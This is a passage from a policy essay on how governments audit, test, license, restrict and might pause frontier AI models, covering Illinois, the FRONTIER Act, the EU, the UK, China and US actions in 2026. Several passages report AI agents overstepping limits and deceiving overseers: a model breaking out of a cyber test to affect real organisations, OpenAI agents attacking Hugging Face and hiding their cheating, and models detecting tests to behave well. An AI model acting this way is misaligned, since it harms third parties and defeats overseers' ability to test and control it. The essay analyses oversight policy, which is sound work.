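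Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the audit works. The company hires an auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on the company's premises, without copying it or taking notes.

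The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the authority to do their jobs. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

This audit checks only compliance, so a company can pass by setting a reckless limit and keeping to it. The assessment of internal controls goes deeper, which matters because a plan does little good if the person in charge of it cannot delay a release. But the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive only the redacted copy. An official who suspects that a redaction hides something serious would have to demand the original, which the company must keep for five years after it stops deploying the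 model.

A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the largest developers, the audit could well cost more than the fine.

### The two layers of the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly audit of large developers would check only whether they follow their own frameworks, and the auditor would not need a federal licence. Very large developers would also have to hire IVOs to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two checks to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument.

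The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each very large developer would then choose a licensed IVO, which could see unredacted records and risk assessments at any time. Every six months the IVO would send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not dispute a finished report before the government saw it.

If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made its determination, which could take weeks if the IVO hesitated. California and New York give a developer a third of that time, 24 hours, to warn the authorities when an incident threatens lives. If the IVO found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent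 danger, it would not have to refer the matter.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day under both the audit and IVO requirements. A company that went without an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois. The bill might also stop the Illinois audits before they begin, because its sponsors list SB 315 among the state laws they want it to preempt.

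King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. Under the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, CAISI rather than the Under Secretary would have licensed the IVOs, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

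### The European rule on outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on testing. For each systemic risk it assesses, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as its own staff. The Code's safety chapter allows two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe or safer, for that risk, than a suitable model whose risks the company already understands well.
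- The company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves companies from repeating expensive tests after every small update, but the company itself judges whether the models are similar. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. Four weeks is not long to find a team that understands both virology and language models, has secure computers and is free when the company needs it. A company that wants to avoid testing could advertise requirements that few teams can meet and let the four weeks run out.

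The AI Office can ask a company about a weak search for risks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can go further and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a company that refuses them access.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the American draft was more onerous than the EU AI Act, because in Europe a manufacturer can declare its own product compliant. This comparison concerns high-risk AI systems, and the Center acknowledges that general-purpose models have separate rules. The gap is much smaller for frontier models.

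### Testing by CAISI and AISI

CAISI and AISI, unlike the Commission, can test a model only if its developer agrees. Computer Weekly wrote in 2024 that MPs were concerned by reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park to allow this testing.

When a company does agree to outside testing, the testing can be thorough. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so it could measure the model's own capabilities. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and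 organisations. AISI published its own account in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Any law that requires more outside testing will also have to address the safety of the tests.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised the reliance on consent. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work but lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and of independent verification of companies' claims. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI thought a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway.

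A power to demand access would have limits. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but that would give it little power over a foreign developer that uploads its weights. Compulsion could also make companies more guarded with an institute that now depends on their goodwill. It is probably best to keep the voluntary arrangements and use the legal power only when companies refuse.

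The matter is more pressing because companies now use unreleased models to build the next ones. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which AISI described evidence that this was speeding up development. AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, according to a transcript the committee's chair published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

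### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews so far, including one of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report has 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, when a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

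Anthropic argued for that rating in its *Risk Report* (2026). It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claimed that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They judged whether the written case was adequate, but did not test the models or audit compliance. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept its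 conclusions.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

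This result is much less reassuring than "low risk, independently confirmed". If a model is safe because it is not very capable, that reason for reassurance disappears when the company builds a more capable one. Anyone who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

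Terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. It also said it would have no veto over METR's published analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR had extensive access to internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether it mattered. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding applied to the models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks before the review.

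Gathering records for an outside reviewer can also reveal incidents that a company missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude got into real systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

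### When the client chooses the auditor

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's ties to the industry are also close enough that an accountant in its position might have to decline the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

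Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the evaluators lack those supervisors' authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But "no" is too strong, because METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though the company could have blocked the review. That criticism has some value, even if it depended on the company's restraint.

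An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a financial reason to be lenient, and the Illinois ban on payment by result does not remove it. The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose its IVO. No developer wants a slow or incompetent IVO, so King thinks competition will favour good ones, but a developer may be just as happy with one that is quick, competent and lenient.

Licensing is the bill's main remedy. An IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. But an IVO's leniency may not show until something goes wrong. By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to be licensed, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,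 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

A more direct remedy is for the government to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for this from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

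Illinois and New York will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, so either state could collect audit fees in the same way. Independently repeating a developer's measurements would be harder. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants the evidence about risk to be public.

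Guaranteed access would help under any of these schemes, because a company could not punish a critical auditor by withholding it. The FRONTIER Act's "at any time" standard is better than Illinois's "reasonably necessary" standard, under which a company could dispute whether an auditor needs each document.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Levi and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies on such rules, count the audit among the most burdensome parts of SB 315. The fee alone is a weak objection, because a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 1 per cent of its revenue, and a company with $30 billion in revenue less than 0.02 per cent. Delay could cost companies far more if an assessment had to finish before each release, but neither the Illinois audit nor the regular IVO reports would require that.

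A more serious concern is that an auditor's notes could reveal training methods to a rival or a safeguard's weak points to an attacker. The Illinois restrictions on copying address much of this risk, but they make it harder for auditors to support their findings if the company disputes them.

The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer, at least for the next few years. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. The 2028 start gives firms some time to hire. King expects former engineers from the big AI companies to help set up the IVOs, and some of these engineers may still own shares in their former employers. In Illinois, the audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the auditors.

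## Government control over the release of models

An outside auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government can stop a developer from releasing it anyway. The US government did this in June 2026, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

### Four forms of control

Governments can control a release in four main ways. They differ most clearly in what happens if officials do nothing.

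| Power | What the company must do | If officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Get approval before release | The model stays unreleased | China's registration of public AI services, in practice |
| Advance access | Let the government examine the model first | The company releases it as planned | US executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) |
| Export restriction | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Foreigners cannot use the model, but citizens can | US directive of 12 June 2026 |
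| Emergency order | Nothing, until officials order it to stop | The release goes ahead | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (bill) |

Under a licensing system, a company cannot release a model until an official approves it, so an undecided official delays the company. If the government can only issue emergency orders, the model stays available while the official is undecided, and the public is exposed to any harm it can cause.

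### From the June order to the August framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

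The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. The 30 days are counted back from that first limited release, and the public launch may come later. The developer does not need government approval at the end of the period. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

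Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, presumably because it could not quickly check each customer's nationality.

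The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The company described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

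Export control law was poorly suited to restricting a chatbot. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Officials could instead have argued that a model might give a foreigner controlled technical information, but the Commerce Department's export bureau had already taken the position that potential access to information does not count as releasing it.

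Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the models became available again the next day. Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the risk that the models would reach the wrong people) and announced that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had needed a licence to serve foreign customers for 18 days.

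OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 while the ban was still in force. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request therefore delayed the public release by about 12 days.

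The voluntary framework was ready by early August, but the administration kept it secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They said the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which probably means those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part, and open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt.

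CBS News reported that the White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

### Is this licensing in practice?

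Lee (2026) claimed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June, while GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval, that the government was in effect licensing models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the same argument at length in August. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. What happened to Anthropic may deter other companies from refusing to comply.

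Section 3(c) of the June order stops officials only from treating that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing, and the Commerce Department used a different law ten days later. An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully set up a permit system without a statute and that courts would immediately block one. That may be true of a formal system, but when a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did, there may be no order for a court to strike down.

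There are also reasons to doubt the claim. A true licensing law would have made it illegal for OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the June order did not. The public evidence is mainly one ban and one delay. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have approved each model since July or merely examined it.

Even so, industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It plausibly describes what has happened since, though this is unproven. The term does not fit American open-weight developers, who can publish their models without anyone's approval.

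The arrangement also lacks the protections that usually come with a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

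Conner warns that the administration could, for example, secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

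### Registration in China

China has required a form of approval since August 2023. Under Article 17 of its interim measures on generative AI services, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The process is officially a filing rather than a licence, but companies wait for clearance before they launch. Regulators cleared Baidu's chatbot Ernie before the company opened it to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect.

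The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, set out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism and obscenity
- discrimination
- commercial misconduct, such as stealing trade secrets
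- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine

The provider, or a firm it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

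A pass mark of 90 per cent makes some sense for offensive or inaccurate answers, which do most of their damage in large numbers, but it would be far too low for instructions for making a nerve agent, where one correct answer could be enough to cause serious harm. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological or chemical weapons. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so the company can use a powerful model internally without registering it.

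By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services, which shows that officials can process many applications without stopping an industry from growing. But checking a chatbot's answers about politics is much easier than testing whether it could break into a power grid, so China's record is weak evidence about how quickly a licensing office for catastrophic risks could work.

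### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Trahan explains as one that is present or impending. This power would apply to any developer of a model above the bill's compute threshold, including small companies that would not need an audit. An order could cover public release, internal use or development, and could be limited to certain users or purposes. Companies would not need permission to release a model.

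The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the following timetable. The example assumes that the company requests a hearing on the last possible day and that the Secretary uses nearly all the time available.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The Secretary gives the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent |
| 0 | The company receives a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, and must comply |
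| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for a decision after the hearing |
| 44 | The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, just before the provisional order would lapse on day 45 |
| 134 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days on a new finding |

A company can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing sooner, because the order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if the Secretary has not issued a final order. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but an official appointed by the Secretary may preside. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but the Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed and must respond within 14 days to a company's request to lift it.

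Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales before a court considered whether the order was justified. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might have to learn of a provisional ban from the company or Congress.

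Anyone who broke an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, that is about an eighth of a day's sales. Some companies might be willing to pay it to keep a popular model online. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because a person who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them and attach the results to the finding. But the section does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never did would never have to produce a technical assessment.

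Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, Anthropic could have asked a court to declare the June directive unenforceable if the directive's purpose had been to prevent such a risk. But Lutnick's letter referred to diversion, and a future Secretary could likewise say that an order was meant to keep technology from foreigners. Even if the directive had been issued under section 8, Anthropic could not have obtained a ruling on an ordinary legal challenge within 18 days. It would have received written reasons, though, and officials would have had to claim that a catastrophe was imminent, which is hard to justify on the basis of a minor jailbreak.

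Britain has no comparable power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment" among the ten gaps in its November report, and recommended action on all of them. It argued that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society accepts, which is a broader principle than the one the American sponsors state. Two of the other gaps are the lack of safety evidence before release and weak safeguards for releases that cannot be undone. A British law that filled all three gaps would go further than section 8, which requires the government to show that a model is dangerous rather than requiring the company to show first that it is safe. But like a British power to demand access, it would give the government little power over companies that develop their models abroad.

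### The case for approval before release

The argument for a licence rests on three premises:

1. Some of the harm that a model can do is irreversible, so stopping it after release is too late.
2. Tests can reveal the danger before release.
3. Officials can judge the results fairly and quickly.

Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because no emergency order could recall the downloaded copies. The FRONTIER Act lets a company publish its transparency report on the same day as the model, so officials might not know about a release in time to stop it. The August framework has a worse version of this weakness because it exempts American open-weight models.

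The premise is weaker for closed models, because the company can withdraw them. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos within hours. But a few days of access may be enough for someone to steal hospital records or get help with a pathogen, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo either.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of danger. Testers can check whether a model could help a criminal by trying many prompts, giving it better tools or training it further on the task to bring out hidden ability. To learn whether it would escape human control, they need to see how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which undermines this second kind of test.

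Safety tests are less reliable if some dangerous models can detect them and behave well while being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerous, and the tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous ones without failing any safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have failed detect the test and pass, the tests catch only 40 per cent, and the chance rises to about 6 per cent. Testing still helps, since the chance was 10 per cent before testing. But official approval could do harm if it persuaded companies and customers to relax their own precautions by more than the test justified.

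The June order also allows only 30 days, whereas METR's November review of Anthropic covered models as they had been 16 weeks earlier. A month is probably enough to measure hacking skill on a standard set of tasks, but it is much less likely to be enough to judge whether a model has hidden misalignment.

Events in 2026 weakened the third premise most. In February the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over military contracts, and four months later it singled out Anthropic's models for export controls. The export control directive may have been justified, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same. But without published reasons, nobody outside government can tell whether it was a safety decision or a punishment. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point will become a political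 tool for a later administration, however good its designers' intentions.

This is a good reason to limit officials' discretion, but not to keep the status quo, because the government already used that discretion in June without a licensing law. A statute with published tests, deadlines, written reasons for decisions and prompt access to a court would leave less room for favouritism than a secret framework does.

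Large companies might also turn a licence to their advantage. They can more easily afford to apply, and they employ the experts whom officials would consult when writing the tests. OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 raised this suspicion. Exempting models below a high capability threshold would protect most small firms, though not a small firm that built a very capable model. The burden of the August framework falls mainly on the three leading closed developers, so the greater worry there is lobbying for exemptions. Competitors could also use the process against each other. According to Transformer, a report from Amazon apparently prompted the June directive. Amazon makes its own models but is also a major investor in Anthropic. Officials need a way to check such reports before acting on them.

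Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A 30-day wait loses the company sales and can keep a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. However, the delays need not add up from one model to the next, because the company can keep building while officials test. It would be a more serious problem if officials had no deadline, because they could delay a release for months by asking for more tests.

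The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. If companies cooperate and Congress adds an emergency power, the government could stop a dangerous closed model at almost the same point as under a licence, without having to approve all the safe ones. However, a company with something to hide could decline the test. Congress could prevent this by requiring advance access, while still letting the company decide whether to release the model unless the Secretary issued an order.

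For the most capable open-weight models, officials would need compulsory access early enough to finish testing before publication. Even then, a release allowed by mistake could not be undone, which makes the case for requiring explicit approval much stronger. In the United States, an approval requirement would also face a constitutional challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish and have not settled whether model weights count as speech.

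## Pauses and bans on development

Controls on releasing a model come too late if it does harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some lawmakers, campaigners and company leaders therefore want to stop or slow development itself. Their four main proposals differ in what would have to stop and for how long.

| Proposal | What stops | When it starts | When it ends | Example |
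|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Work on one kind of system | When the law takes effect | Never, unless the legislature repeals it | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) |
| General pause | Work on all models above a certain level | On a set date | After a fixed time, or once rules are in place | The same bill's pause on advanced AI |
| Required wait | Use of a much stronger new model to help build the next one | Each time a company finishes such a model | After perhaps 60 to 90 days | Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 |
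| Triggered stop | Work on the dangerous model | When a stated danger sign appears | When safeguards are good enough | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

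### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 to restrict AI development. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The reach of the first ban depends heavily on whether "human" means an average person or an expert, since a model can beat most people at a task long before it beats the best.

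The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, and many ordinary models now exceed it. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no deadline for this, so opponents of AI in Congress could prolong the pause for years by blocking the department's budget.

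A licensing system would follow. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

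The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it does not pass. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers in Britain have also proposed a ban.

### Would the ban catch today's models?

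Nobody has clearly built a superintelligence, but the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" one. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is enough. The bill lists six, including the ability to:

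- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Existing models seem to have at least three of these. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26 per cent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. This is partial automation and probably also great acceleration.

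The Hugging Face attack is evidence of hacking and deception. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

The other two traits are less certain. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, but this does not show that they would. Whether a model modifies its own functions depends on what counts as a function. Many coding agents can edit the software around them, but this does not change the model's weights.

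Reason opposes the bill and points out that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research. If that is accurate, the ban would cover systems that companies already use. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true of the compute threshold, but the list of traits is broader, and the deception trait, read literally, could cover a chatbot that bluffs in a card game.

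A company might be able to keep its model by removing the forbidden trait, since under the sponsors' summary the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Removing the trait would be difficult for a model like Mythos, which is good at hacking because it is good at understanding software. It would be better to set a measurable level for each trait, such as a score on a standard hacking test. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to decide which of today's models to ignore, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

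### A ban on AI that builds better AI

In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hoped it might win Republican support.

The worry is a feedback loop. GovAI notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but that a company could run enough copies of a capable model to add the equivalent of millions more. Those copies would help build a better model, whose copies would do the next round of research even faster. Years of progress might then take months, leaving little time to test each model before it helped make its successor.

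There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

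A narrow ban would leave medical and commercial uses alone but would be hard to draft. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. If Congress banned any use of AI in AI research, it would outlaw the coding tools that programmers at every leading company use. If it banned only full automation, a company could evade the ban by keeping one employee to approve the AI's decisions.

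Congress could instead limit the share of research that AI does without close supervision. Anthropic's figure shows that a company can estimate this share. A limit could quickly become urgent. If the share kept rising at the same pace, it would pass 50 per cent in about January 2027, the month the next Congress first meets.

### Pacing and the required wait

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, rather than for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and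 Meta*.

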